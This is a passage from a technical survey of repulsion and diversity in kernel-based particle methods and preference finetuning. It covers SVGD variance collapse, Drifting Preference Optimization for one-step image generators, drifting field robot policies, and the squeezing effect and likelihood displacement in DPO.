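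They also tested two ways to remove the collapse, both with ten particles in the repulsion. Using many more particles to estimate the pull worked, but the number needed grew in proportion to the dimension. Drawing fresh particles for each step also worked, but SVGD has no generator to draw them from. They had to carry each new batch through all the earlier steps, so the computation grew with the square of the number of steps.

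The MMD flow needs neither correction. It estimates the pull from kernel slopes at target samples, which are much less noisy, and its variance tends to the correct value in the same limit.

### Particles that stay where they start

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, show that SVGD can miss modes even in one dimension. When the target was a mixture of five normal distributions, all the particles ended up in the mode nearest the starting point. On a two-dimensional grid of 16 modes, the particles found only the four next to where they began. Even when the particles reached several modes, most gathered in the nearest one, so the proportion of particles in each mode was wrong.

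D'Angelo and Fortuin tried six kernel bandwidths from 0.001 to 100, as well as the median rule, and none gave a significant improvement. SVGD's pull is an average of the target's slopes at the particles, so a mode that no particle has reached contributes nothing to it, however wide the kernel. In the drifting and MMD fields, however, target samples from an unvisited mode can attract particles if the kernel is wide enough.

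Annealed SVGD addresses this by weakening the pull at first. It multiplies the pull by a factor γ that rises from near 0 to 1, which is equivalent to replacing the target p with the flatter distribution p^γ. The repulsion spreads the particles out while γ is small, and the pull then gathers them into modes. A linear rise worked poorly. A schedule that switches quickly between the two phases and one that repeats them in cycles both did better.

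The cyclical version found all 16 modes on the grid, and on an irregular mixture it also approximately recovered each mode's share. In a test with five modes in 100 dimensions and 5,000 particles, plain SVGD collapsed to one mode, while both better schedules reached all five. These successes don't remove the exponential crossing times that McBride and colleagues found for well-separated modes.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

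| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several bandwidths | Distance | The widest must span the gaps between modes |
| Adaptive kernel | Distance | Choosing or learning a new kernel during training |
| Heavy-tailed or distance kernel | Distance | Less emphasis on separating near-duplicates |
| Transport plan | Distance | An iterative calculation at every step |
| One-dimensional projections | Dimension; also distance when combined with transport | Many directions, which may need optimising |
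| Learned features | Dimension | No force along differences that the features omit |
| Learned velocity field | Dimension | Training a second network on many particles |
| Annealing | Starting point | A phase that disturbs the existing distribution |

Widening the kernel is the simplest way to reach distant modes. In the example with modes at ±2, raising h from 0.71 to 2 increases the drifting velocity from 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.35. But the wide kernel barely controls the spread inside a mode. Suppose a target mode has standard deviation 0.1 and the model's version has 0.05. With h = 0.1, the field pushes each particle outwards by 30% of its distance from the centre per step, compared with only 0.2% with h = 2. Summing the fields from several bandwidths, as Deng and colleagues do, covers both scales with little extra computation because the distances can be reused.

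Gretton and colleagues note that the MMD flow converges much better when the kernel adapts to where the model's particles currently are relative to the target's. A wide kernel can then close large gaps early in training, and a narrower one can correct the details later.

The kernel's tail matters as much as its width. For the same two modes and 2h² = 1, the velocity of the MMD flow is −2.7 × 10⁻⁷ with a Gaussian kernel, −0.017 with the inverse multiquadric kernel 1/√(1 + ‖x − y‖²/2h²), and −0.3 with the kernel −‖x − y‖. The last velocity is the same however far apart the modes are, because with that kernel every sample pushes or pulls equally hard at any distance. Near-duplicates therefore repel each other no more strongly than samples from different modes do. Heavy tails do not prevent variance collapse in SVGD, however. Zhuo and colleagues found similar behaviour in high dimensions with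 the inverse multiquadric kernel.

A transport plan also removes the distance problem. As its entropy term shrinks, the exact Sinkhorn velocity in the example approaches −1.5. In their small experiments, Gretton and colleagues ran 100 rounds of the Sinkhorn algorithm for each plan. Projecting the samples onto random lines and matching them by sorting takes less computation. For two modes in d dimensions, this gives an average velocity of −1.5/d, which is small but doesn't shrink as the modes move apart.

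Projections can also help in high dimensions. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Gong, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) applies SVGD's kernel to one-dimensional projections, where distances do not grow with the dimension. This version kept the variance of a standard normal target close to correct as the dimension rose, while plain SVGD severely underestimated it. However, the method needs a projection direction for each coordinate and has to optimise these directions, because a random one may miss the difference between the distributions.

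Zhuo and colleagues instead split the problem into small groups of related variables. This requires knowing which variables are conditionally independent, and *Augmented Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2023) points out that good results depend on sparse correlations. Image pixels and text embeddings have no such ready-made structure.

Dong and colleagues replace the kernel field with a neural network trained to approximate the Wasserstein velocity. In 100 dimensions, the network gave a variance of 0.97, and a projection method called GSVGD gave 1.00. On a mixture with four modes, the error was 39.6 for SVGD, 3.5 for GSVGD and 2.1 for the network. These results show that the collapse comes from the kernel and isn't inherent in moving particles. But the network has to learn the field from the particles, and a group of eight would give it very little data.

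Two other remedies change what the particles do. Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues (2025), in *ELBOing Stein*, let each particle describe a small distribution instead of a single point. Fewer particles can then represent the spread, but the user has to choose the form of these distributions. Nüsken (2024), in *Stein Transport for Bayesian Inference*, moves particles along a planned path from a starting distribution to the target. If we start from the reference model and aim for the tilted distribution, the path is

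p_t(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(t r(x)/β), with t rising from 0 to 1.

This suits finetuning better than annealed SVGD, because annealing also flattens p_ref, which pushes particles towards outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. Nüsken reports much less variance collapse than with SVGD. The method solves a system of n linear equations at each step, which is trivial for small groups, but it needs the gradients of both the reward and log p_ref.

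### Small groups that start with every mode

Preference finetuning starts from a model that already covers the modes, so it avoids the bad starting points in D'Angelo and Fortuin's tests. The repulsion mainly has to preserve existing variety. A short-range force can do this in principle, but it has to act through a group of perhaps 8 to 32 outputs.

A short-range force acts only when a group contains at least two samples from the same mode. If a mode has 10% of the probability, only 19% of groups of eight contain two or more samples from it, compared with 84% of groups of 32. Even then, the samples may be too far apart for a narrow kernel to repel them if the space has many dimensions.

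A wide kernel reaches every sample but barely distinguishes between modes. In 1,000 dimensions with unit variance in each, two samples from the same mode have a typical squared distance of 2,000. If the centres of two modes are ten standard deviations apart, the squared distance between a sample from one and a sample from the other is about 2,100. A kernel wide enough to assign a similarity of 0.37 to the same-mode pair assigns 0.35 to the cross-mode pair. The repulsion then pushes each sample away from the group's average, and a model could satisfy it by producing samples from a few extreme modes.

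Wide kernels also make the balance between pull and repulsion delicate. Under the drifting field, with a standard normal target and h² = 100, repulsion that is 1% too weak collapses the model to a point, and repulsion that is 1% too strong doubles its variance. Counting each sample as its own neighbour is enough to upset this balance, because it weakens the repulsion by 28% in a group of eight and by 8% in a group of 32 when the similarity between samples is 1/e.

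A reward gradient makes the mismatch worse because it acts at full strength, while the kernel smooths the repulsion. For a standard normal model, the smoothed repulsion is 1/(1 + h²) of the true −∇log q, or about 1% at h² = 100. Adding the smoothed repulsion to the reward gradient with coefficient β therefore gives far less repulsion than the KL term would.

The outlook is better than one would expect from these numbers, for two reasons. First, images and embeddings vary in fewer independent directions than they have coordinates. Zhuo and colleagues prove their bound for bounded data, such as pixels, by assuming that each coordinate stays unpredictable given the earlier ones, which they call a strong assumption. A kernel on learned features can reduce the dimension further. Second, the generator supplies new samples at every step, so errors in the force can average out over many updates,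 as they did when Ba and colleagues drew fresh particles.

If training empties a mode, the frozen reference model can still produce samples from it. A mode with 10% of the reference model's probability appears in 57% of groups of eight reference samples and 97% of groups of 32. Those samples can pull the model's outputs back to the mode only if the kernel is wide enough to act over the distance between them, or if a transport plan matches the outputs to the samples.

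## Preference pairs as attraction and repulsion in one-step image generators

Drifting Preference Optimization (DrPO) applies a kernel field to preference finetuning. It takes its attracting samples from the model's own best outputs and from a frozen reference model. In *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) test it on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, relatives of the Stable Diffusion image model that turn noise into a picture in a single network pass.

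The standard finetuning methods are poorly suited to one-step image generators. DPO needs the probability of a given picture, which nobody can compute for these generators, and Flow-GRPO relies on a series of denoising steps, which they don't have. DRaFT does apply, but it uses reward gradients, which take a lot of computation when the reward model is large and are unavailable when the reward is a program that returns right or wrong. DrPO uses the reward only to rank pictures, so it doesn't need reward gradients.

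### One training step

With the default settings, DrPO processes a prompt like this:

1. Draw 24 noise vectors. The current generator and the frozen reference model each turn them into 24 images.
2. Convert all the images into feature vectors with a fixed encoder.
3. Score the current generator's images with the reward model and form 12 random pairs. The better image of each pair joins the winner set and the other joins the loser set.
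4. Compute the preference field, which pulls each image's features towards the winners and pushes them away from the losers.
5. Compute the reference field, which pulls the features towards the reference images and pushes them away from the current generator's images.
6. Add the two fields, with weight λ on the reference field, and move each feature vector a step along the sum. Treat the result as a fixed target and adjust the generator so that its features move towards it.

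Both fields are drifting fields. For a Gaussian kernel and up to constant factors, they are

V_pref = γ(∇log w_h − ∇log l_h) and V_ref = ∇log p_ref,h − ∇log q_h,

where w_h and l_h are the smoothed densities of winners and losers, and γ is the preference strength. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that ordinary RLHF replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each output, and that this is an approximation. DrPO goes the other way. It starts from scores and keeps only who beat whom.

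The reference field differs in one detail from the field that Deng and colleagues use. Their code leaves each sample out of its own repelling set, as does *CoDrift* (2026), a later drifting method for reinforcement learning. The published steps of DrPO do not. Including every sample has a side benefit: the reference images come from the same noise vectors as the current ones, so the two sets are identical before the first update and the pull and push cancel exactly.

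Once the sets differ, a narrow kernel gives each image almost no push, because its nearest neighbour in the repelling set is itself. The remaining force is a pull towards the closest reference image, which early in training is usually the one made from the same noise. This pull also protects variety, because different noise vectors have different reference images, but it does so by tying outputs to fixed points rather than by making them repel one another.

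### Where the ideal field comes to rest

Jiang and colleagues do not derive the equilibrium of their field. The derivation below is new and assumes a Gaussian kernel narrow enough not to blur the densities, a very large batch, full-strength repulsion and no tied scores.

Let u(x) be the percentile rank of output x, meaning the share of the model's current outputs that score below it. In a random pair, x wins with probability u and loses with probability 1 − u. An output at the 75th percentile therefore has win/loss odds of 3. The density of winners is 2uq and the density of losers is 2(1 − u)q, so

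V_pref = γ∇log(u/(1 − u)).

The model density q cancels because repulsion from losers contains a push out of crowded regions, −∇log q, and attraction to winners contains an equal pull into them. The loser set therefore does not help preserve diversity, even though it pushes samples away. Only the repulsion from the reference field resists crowding.

Write λ for the effective strength of that field, with any constant factors included, and a for the ratio γ/λ. The two fields cancel everywhere when

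q(x) ∝ p_ref(x) (u(x)/(1 − u(x)))^a.

This looks like the tilted distribution with log(u/(1 − u)) as the reward and 1/a in place of β. But u depends on q, so the reward changes whenever the model does. The reward's average over the model's outputs is always zero, so training cannot raise it.

To solve the equation, let s be an output's percentile in the reference model. Both u and s order outputs by reward, so the ratio of q to p_ref is du/ds, and

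C ds = ((1 − u)/u)^a du, where C = ∫₀¹ ((1 − t)/t)^a dt.

Near t = 0 the integrand behaves like t^(−a), so the integral is finite only if a < 1, in which case C = πa/sin(πa). If a ≥ 1, no distribution satisfies the equilibrium condition.

| a = γ/λ | Reference percentile of the median output | Share kept by the reference's lower half | KL(q‖p_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67th | 33% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 82nd | 16% | 0.45 |
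| 0.75 | 93rd | 3% | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 98th | 0.04% | 2.21 |
| 1 or more | No equilibrium | – | – |

The last column is log C because the average of log(u/(1 − u)) is zero. How far the model ends up from the reference therefore depends only on a, whatever the reward function is.

The threshold can be derived from a simple case in which reward rises along a line and the outputs follow a logistic distribution of width w. Ranking pushes every output towards higher reward with force γ/w, while repulsion pushes the very worst outputs away from the rest, towards lower reward, with force λ/w. Both forces grow at the same rate as the outputs bunch together, so the stronger one stays stronger. If γ exceeds λ, even the worst outputs move towards higher reward, and the population keeps contracting towards the top of the reward range.

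The slope of a fixed reward, by contrast, stays the same as the outputs bunch together, while the repulsion grows until it stops the contraction. If the reward is also bounded, the equilibrium is the tilted distribution, which exists and keeps full support for every β above zero.

Ranks also don't depend on the size of reward gaps. If every image in one of two equally likely modes outscores every image in the other, the lower-scoring mode is the lower half of the reference distribution. At a = 0.5, it keeps 16% of the probability at equilibrium, whether the gap is 0.001 or 10. Under a fixed reward, it would keep 0.005% with a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, but almost exactly half with a gap of 0.001 and β = 0.1. Ranking therefore preserves more of the weaker mode when the reward is steep, but also shrinks it over a trivial difference that may be only noise in the reward model.

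A modest run may never reach these shares. The ideal field moves samples continuously, so here too they would cross slowly between separated modes, and the first effect would be a loss of spread within modes.

The threshold also depends on the judge ranking every pair correctly. If the judge picks the wrong image in one pair out of ten, the odds stay between 1/9 and 9, so the integral is finite and an equilibrium exists for every a. At a = 1, the median output would then be at the reference's 87th percentile. A wide kernel has a similar effect because it blurs winners and losers together. DrPO's reward model ranks the same images the same way every time, so the only softening comes from the kernel and the small batch.

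### What the rescaling changes

In the actual software, a = 1 is not necessarily a setting to avoid, because DrPO borrows the normalisation steps of Deng and colleagues, which change the balance between the fields.

For each kernel radius, the algorithm divides the preference field and the reference field by their respective root-mean-square sizes over the batch. This division cancels γ, which scales the preference field beforehand, so only λ sets the balance between the two fields. Jiang and colleagues report no values for γ, λ or the radii.

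The rescaling also removes information about distance from equilibrium. In the ideal dynamics, the reference field is weak when the model is close to the reference and strengthens as the model moves away. After rescaling, its overall size is the same either way, and only its direction and its pattern across the batch can change. With a single radius, both fields have size 1, so they can cancel everywhere only if λ is exactly 1. Otherwise the combined field has size at least |1 − λ|, and the outputs keep moving until training stops. Adding the fields from several radii allows more cancellation, but the learning rate and the number of steps still probably affect the final spread as much as the nominal balance of forces does.

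The algorithm also amplifies noise in the same way. If all 24 images get the same score, the winner and loser sets are random, but the algorithm still scales the resulting field up to full strength unless it discards ties. Ties almost never happen with learned scores, but they often do with right-or-wrong scores. When a model succeeds 8% of the time, about 14% of groups of 24 contain no correct image, so all their scores tie.

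DrPO also normalises similarities across both the rows and the columns of the batch, as the original drifting algorithm does. This multiplies the two fields by different factors, each of which varies from place to place. Even without the rescaling, the fields would therefore sum to zero at a somewhat different distribution from the ideal one.

Deng and colleagues tested how much the balance between attraction and repulsion matters by training ordinary drifting models to generate images from scratch with one force too strong. FID, where lower is better, was 8.46 with equal forces, 41 with attraction 1.5 times too strong, 46 with repulsion 1.5 times too strong, and 177 with no repulsion. These results suggest that a model needs the repulsive term to learn a whole distribution, although FID does not isolate a loss of modes.

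DrPO briefly trains a small set of weights added to an already trained generator, so an imbalance has less time to cause damage.

### Results on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo

The main experiments used PickScore, a model trained to predict which image people would choose for a prompt, as the training reward. The table gives scores on 424 test prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100. The training reward did not include the aesthetic score.

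| Method | Needs reward gradients | SD-Turbo: PickScore | SD-Turbo: aesthetic | SDXL-Turbo: PickScore | SDXL-Turbo: aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | – | 21.88 | 6.05 | 22.45 | 6.06 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 24.69 | 6.82 | 24.45 | 6.71 |
| One-step DPO | No | 22.02 | 6.08 | 22.77 | 6.23 |
| One-step GRPO | No | 21.98 | 6.08 | 22.50 | 6.08 |
| DrPO | No | 23.49 | 6.49 | 23.66 | 6.72 |

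DrPO achieves about three fifths of DRaFT's gain in PickScore on both models without differentiating the reward. The comparison with DPO and GRPO is less informative because Jiang and colleagues had to invent one-step versions of both, and these barely improved on the starting model.

DRaFT's higher scores came with visible artefacts. Qwen3-VL, a separate vision-language model, compared pairs of images for the same prompt and preferred DrPO's to those of the one-step baselines, including DRaFT. With HPSv3, a large reward model, each update took 6.2 seconds for DrPO and 21.6 seconds for DRaFT.

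The method can learn from rewards that have no gradient, such as scores from GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Training SD-Turbo separately on each kind of task raised its accuracy from 33.8% to 42.5% on counting, from 46.5% to 55.6% on prompts with two objects, and from 8% to 13% on position.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the parts of the field on SD-Turbo:

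- **Candidates.** Raising the number of images per prompt from 16 to 24 increased PickScore from 23.24 to 23.53. Going to 32 added only 0.04.
- **Kernel.** Gaussian, Laplace, exponential and cosine kernels all scored between 23.50 and 23.63, although only the Gaussian has the theoretical justification.
- **Features.** Three versions of the default encoder scored about 23.5, while features from DINOv2, another pretrained image encoder, reached only 22.28. Using the generator's raw latent vectors lowered the aesthetic score from 6.05 to 4.54, well below the untrained model.

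The failure with raw latents fits the theory of kernels in high dimensions, where distances hardly distinguish similar images from different ones. Deng and colleagues also could not get drifting to work on ImageNet without a feature encoder. The choice of features limits diversity as well as quality, because nothing pushes apart two images that differ only in something the encoder ignores, such as layout or facial identity.

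The most relevant ablation concerns the reference field, which contains the only force against crowding. In the third row, a perceptual loss replaces this field and keeps each image close to its counterpart from the reference model. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and HPSv2 is another learned preference score.

| SD-Turbo model | PickScore | Aesthetic | CLIP | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
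| Before finetuning | 21.88 | 6.05 | 26.47 | 35.80 |
| DrPO without a reference term | 23.55 | 6.60 | 25.88 | 34.85 |
| DrPO with a perceptual loss | 23.42 | 6.46 | 25.98 | 34.90 |
| DrPO with the reference field | 23.49 | 6.49 | 26.22 | 35.07 |

Removing the reference field raises PickScore slightly, from 23.49 to 23.55, but keeping it recovers more than half of the CLIP score that finetuning otherwise loses. All four scores rate one image at a time, so they don't measure variety.

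The paper reports no measurement of diversity in the main text or appendix. It lists FID among its metrics but gives no FID values in any table. The main evaluation generated images from five seeds per prompt, enough to calculate a rough mean pairwise distance. The claim that DrPO's self-repulsion preserves variety is therefore a prediction from the form of the field, and these experiments don't show whether the version without self-repulsion collapsed.

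Deng and colleagues did check coverage for their original drifting models, using recall, the share of real images that lie close to some generated image in feature space. Their latent-space models reached 0.62, compared with 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, an earlier one-step generator, and 0.57 and 0.59 for two multi-step diffusion and flow models. The drifting models had real images from every class as attracting samples throughout training and no preference field opposing that attraction, so the result does not carry over to DrPO.

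An offline version of DrPO uses fixed pairs of preferred and rejected images from a dataset instead of ranking new ones. The odds of winning therefore no longer depend on the current model, which removes the moving target that creates the threshold. This version learned better than one-step DPO. However, many preference datasets hold one pair per prompt, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a field built from so few points, which may be far from anything the model now produces, is fragile.

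### The same construction in robot control

Koo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting Field Policy*, use a very similar field to train robots. The policy outputs short sequences of movements, and a critic network estimates the future reward from each. The ideal target is again a tilted distribution, proportional to π_old exp(Q/α), where π_old is a slowly updated copy of the policy, Q is the critic's estimate and α has the same role as β.

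Nobody can sample from this target directly, so the method draws 16 candidate actions from π_old and keeps the best two or four as attracting samples. The policy's current actions are the repelling samples. Another drifting loss uses recorded actions as attracting samples to keep the policy close to past behaviour. Koo and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates grows, the selected set approaches π_old restricted to its top-scoring fraction. The resulting error in the loss is at most a constant times the distance between this truncated distribution and the tilted target.

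Truncation is harsher than tilting because it gives rejected actions zero probability, and its effect compounds. If the policy matched its target exactly and π_old then caught up, the next round would keep the best quarter of the previous best quarter, and after five rounds only the top 0.1% of the original actions would remain. Updating π_old slowly delays this narrowing but doesn't change the end result. The recorded actions only partly counteract it, because the record also fills up with new actions that the critic has chosen.

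Across 12 simulated manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 95.8% of the time after online training, compared with 86.8% for the best earlier method. Without the selected actions, which serve as attracting samples, it reached 88.4%. On tasks with three cubes, success was 54.5% with one selected action and 90.4% with four. The bandwidth h had an even larger effect on tasks with four cubes, where success was zero at h = 0.01, 98.4% at h = 0.05 and 99.6% at h = 0.1.

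These success rates don't measure spread directly, but one test gives indirect evidence about it. At each decision, the robot can sample several actions and execute the one the critic rates highest. On nine of the tasks, success rose from 72.2% with one sample to 96.7% with four. Choosing among identical samples cannot help, so the trained policy must still have produced different actions. This result doesn't show whether those actions belonged to different modes.

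Repulsion can vanish in this setting. *Implicit Drifting Policy* (2026) considers a dataset with one recorded action per situation and a policy represented by a single predicted action. The repelling mean is then the prediction itself, so the repulsion is zero. The attraction points straight at the recorded action for any kernel, so the method reduces to ordinary regression. Koo and colleagues avoid this exact case by generating eight actions per situation, and they rely on similar situations in the data to supply alternative actions.

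The same limit applies to any group of fully merged outputs, which can separate again only if samples elsewhere attract them. In a two-dimensional test by Deng and colleagues, a model that started on one of two modes recovered the other because the target's samples there attracted it. In DrPO, only the reference images can provide this attraction, because the winners all come from the collapsed model.

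## How shared network weights spread the effect of a preference pair

A kernel field gives each output its own displacement, but all the outputs share the network's weights, so an update aimed at one output also moves others.

### The kernel inside the network

Franceschi, Gartrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying GANs and Score-Based Diffusion as Generative Particle Models*, work out how the outputs then move. Let a generator g turn noise z into an output g(z), and let v(z) be the velocity that this output would have as a free particle. Gradient steps on the weights θ instead give it, up to the learning rate, the velocity

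dg(z)/dt = E_z′[K(z, z′) v(z′)], where K(z, z′) = ∇g(z)ᵀ∇g(z′)

and the slopes are taken with respect to θ. K is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is large when the weight changes that move one output also move the other. Each output therefore follows a weighted average of all the velocities, and it moves freely only if K vanishes between different noise vectors.

SVGD averages velocities in a similar way, but the designer picks its kernel as a function of the distance between outputs and can tune the bandwidth. The architecture and current weights determine the tangent kernel, which can strongly couple two images that look nothing alike.

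In a network with only two outputs, where K is 1 between each output and itself and c between the two, the free velocities a and b become (a + cb)/2 and (b + ca)/2. If c = 0.5 and the reward pushes a close-up at +3 and a sleeping dog at −1, the sleeping dog moves at +0.25, against its reward slope. An output moving this way can leave its basin, which a free particle never does, so reward-gradient training can lose whole modes.

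Coupling also weakens repulsion. Two outputs that repel each other at +1 and −1 each move away at a speed of only (1 − c)/2. With c = 0.9, that is a tenth of their speed without coupling.

### Three factors in one update

For language models, Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one training step into three factors. If the step uses example x_u and we observe the model's predictions on x_o, then for a small learning rate η

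Δ log q(· | x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u).

- **The residual, G,** is the slope of the loss with respect to the logits. For ordinary training on an answer y, it equals q(· | x_u) − e_y, where e_y is 1 at y and 0 elsewhere.
- **The tangent kernel, K,** carries the change in logits from x_u to x_o.
- **The softmax term, A,** turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting their average under q. It keeps the probabilities summing to one.

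For text, x includes the prompt and the tokens before the current one, and the formula sums the effects of every token in the training answer. The analysis assumes that the relative influence between examples stays fairly stable during training.

A handwritten-digit classifier illustrates K. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike. In language models, Ren and Sutherland found that answers written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another regardless of how much their meanings differed, so K did not separate these answers by meaning.

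DPO has two residuals with opposite signs, one for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. Both include the factor β(1 − a), where a is the logistic function of the reward gap between the two answers, so the update shrinks as training widens that gap.

### The squeezing effect

Pushing down an unlikely answer can concentrate probability on the most likely one. Suppose a model gives four outputs probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last with a step size of 1. The update reverses the sign of the ordinary residual, adding q − e_y to the logits, which changes them by +0.60, +0.30, +0.09 and −0.99. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 1.093, 0.405, 0.098 and 0.004, which sum to 1.600. Dividing by this sum gives the first updated row below. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which measures the effective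 number of outputs.

| Update | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 2.54 |
| Push down output 4 | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 | 2.21 |
| Push down output 1 | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 | 2.75 |
| Raise output 3 and push down output 4 | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.213 | 0.003 | 2.82 |

The top output gains 0.083 in probability, but at most 0.010 of that can come from the rejected output. The rest comes from outputs 2 and 3, even though neither was rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the most likely output other than the rejected one always gains probability, and show that the others lose more when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected output is less likely.

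The last row shows an exception, where the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text and the two q terms in the residuals cancel. The update then raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves the rest unchanged, so there is no squeezing. In a pair of long answers, this cancellation is exact only up to and including the first token where they differ. After that the contexts diverge, and how much of the push remains depends on K.

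### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland tested the theory on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two chat datasets. During training they tracked the log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers, of rephrased versions of both, and of unrelated text.

Under DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen answer, the rejected answer and their rephrasings all fell. The chosen answer fell more slowly than its rephrasings, and the rejected answer fell faster than its rephrasings, as the decomposition predicts. Probability moved to the most likely token at each position of the chosen answer, and the sum of these tokens' log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Ordinary training on the chosen answers had raised their log-probability more slowly, from about −130 to −90.

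This is good evidence that each next-token distribution became more peaked. It is less direct evidence about the diversity of whole answers, because Ren and Sutherland did not count distinct responses. They did see more repeated phrases, which squeezing would encourage.

Their remedy is to train the model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones. The rejected answers are then no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top tokens gained less probability during DPO than under the usual procedure, and other answers lost less. Two language models compared the model's replies with those from the usual procedure.

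| DPO epochs | Win rate, GPT-3.5 as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra imitation slightly worsens results at first but improves them after DPO, though the size of the improvement varies by judge. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) acts more directly by weakening the gradient from a rejected answer once its probability becomes extremely low.

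### Gradient entanglement

Squeezing is not the only reason that a chosen answer can lose probability. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, point out that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the weights. After one small step,

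Δ log q(chosen) ≈ C(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

Δ log q(rejected) ≈ C(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²),

where C is positive. The gap never shrinks, but both answers can move the same way. For example, if the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, their inner product is 1.6. The chosen answer changes by −0.6C and the rejected one by −2.4C, so the gap widens while both become less likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. It is the tangent kernel's effect again, since g_w·g_l combines K with the two residuals.

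When Yuan and colleagues trained models on preferences between summaries, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries tended to rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama-3 8B. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a drop in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement, and found that it could happen even when an eight-billion-parameter model trained on a single example.

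Shared wording strengthens the coupling between the chosen and rejected answers. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one gained probability and the rejected one lost it. When both answers ended with the same words, the chosen one lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

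The formula does not fully predict these runs. With the shared endings, the chosen answer's probability fell even though the inner product stayed below the level at which that fall should start. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation is too loose. They suggest dividing each gradient by its length, or contrasting only the tokens that matter.

Entanglement alone is not enough to predict how diversity will change, because when both answers lose probability, the lost probability could go to one dominant output or to many new ones. The squeezing effect predicts that it goes to the dominant output.

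### Displacement without a softmax

Likelihood displacement also occurs in image and video diffusion models. *Beyond Reward Margin* (Xu, Kai and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar decomposition for them, with a tangent kernel that compares how weight changes move the model's denoising predictions. The displacement comes through this kernel. There is no softmax to shift probability to the most likely output, since each denoising step is a Gaussian whose mean the network predicts. DPO's updates are strongest when the reward gap between two samples is small, but they then change the network's predictions for both samples in nearly the same way, so lowering the rejected sample's likelihood also lowers the chosen one's.

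Xu and colleagues identify a second failure at large gaps, where the gradient vanishes and the chosen sample stops improving. Their method, PG-DPO, weakens the rejected sample's term at small gaps and adds direct training on the chosen sample at large ones. On the video model VideoCrafter2, ordinary DPO lowered the likelihood of both samples, while PG-DPO steadily raised the chosen sample's likelihood. On Wanx2.1, a larger model, a score for how well videos match their prompts was 0.46 before finetuning, 0.48 after DPO and 0.63 after PG-DPO.

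Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found the same problem in image models. Diffusion-DPO, the usual adaptation of DPO, uses denoising errors in place of log-probabilities. It can widen the gap by making the rejected image's error worse, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the errors for both images rose. Writing L_w and L_l for the errors of the preferred and rejected images, Fu and colleagues show that a small step does not raise L_w if the weight λ on the rejected image satisfies

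λ ≤ ‖∇L_w‖² / (∇L_w·∇L_l)

whenever the inner product is positive. At λ = 1 this is Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen answer to gain. Diffusion-SDPO estimates the limit at each step and scales down the rejected image's gradient. The table gives PickScore, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 20.88 | 22.90 |
| Preferred images only | 21.68 | 22.28 |
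| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 22.88 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 21.74 | 23.08 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of the safeguard's benefit seems to come from ignoring the rejected images. The safeguard set their weight to a tenth of the estimated limit when the gradients conflicted, and training on preferred images alone did almost as well. But on SDXL, the rejected images clearly helped. Xu et al. and Fu et al. measured likelihood, error and quality, but not variety, so the link from displacement to diversity collapse remains untested in these models.

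### When pushing samples away preserves variety

Repulsion from rejected samples tends to reduce diversity when those samples are already unlikely and the model's distribution is peaked. Repulsion among the model's own samples increases diversity if it acts most strongly on the most crowded outputs. The softmax example makes these conditions precise. After a small push against output y, another output i gains probability only if

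q_i > Σⱼ qⱼ² − q_y.

The sum is 0.46 in the example. Pushing down output 4 sets the threshold at 0.45, which only output 1 exceeds. Pushing down output 1 makes the threshold negative, so everything else gains. The entropy H rises only if

q_y (log q_y + H) > Cov(q, log q),

where the covariance is over samples from the model and is never negative. The rejected output must therefore have a probability above e^(−H), which is 0.39 here. Off-policy DPO, which uses fixed answers written by people or other models, will often fail this test.

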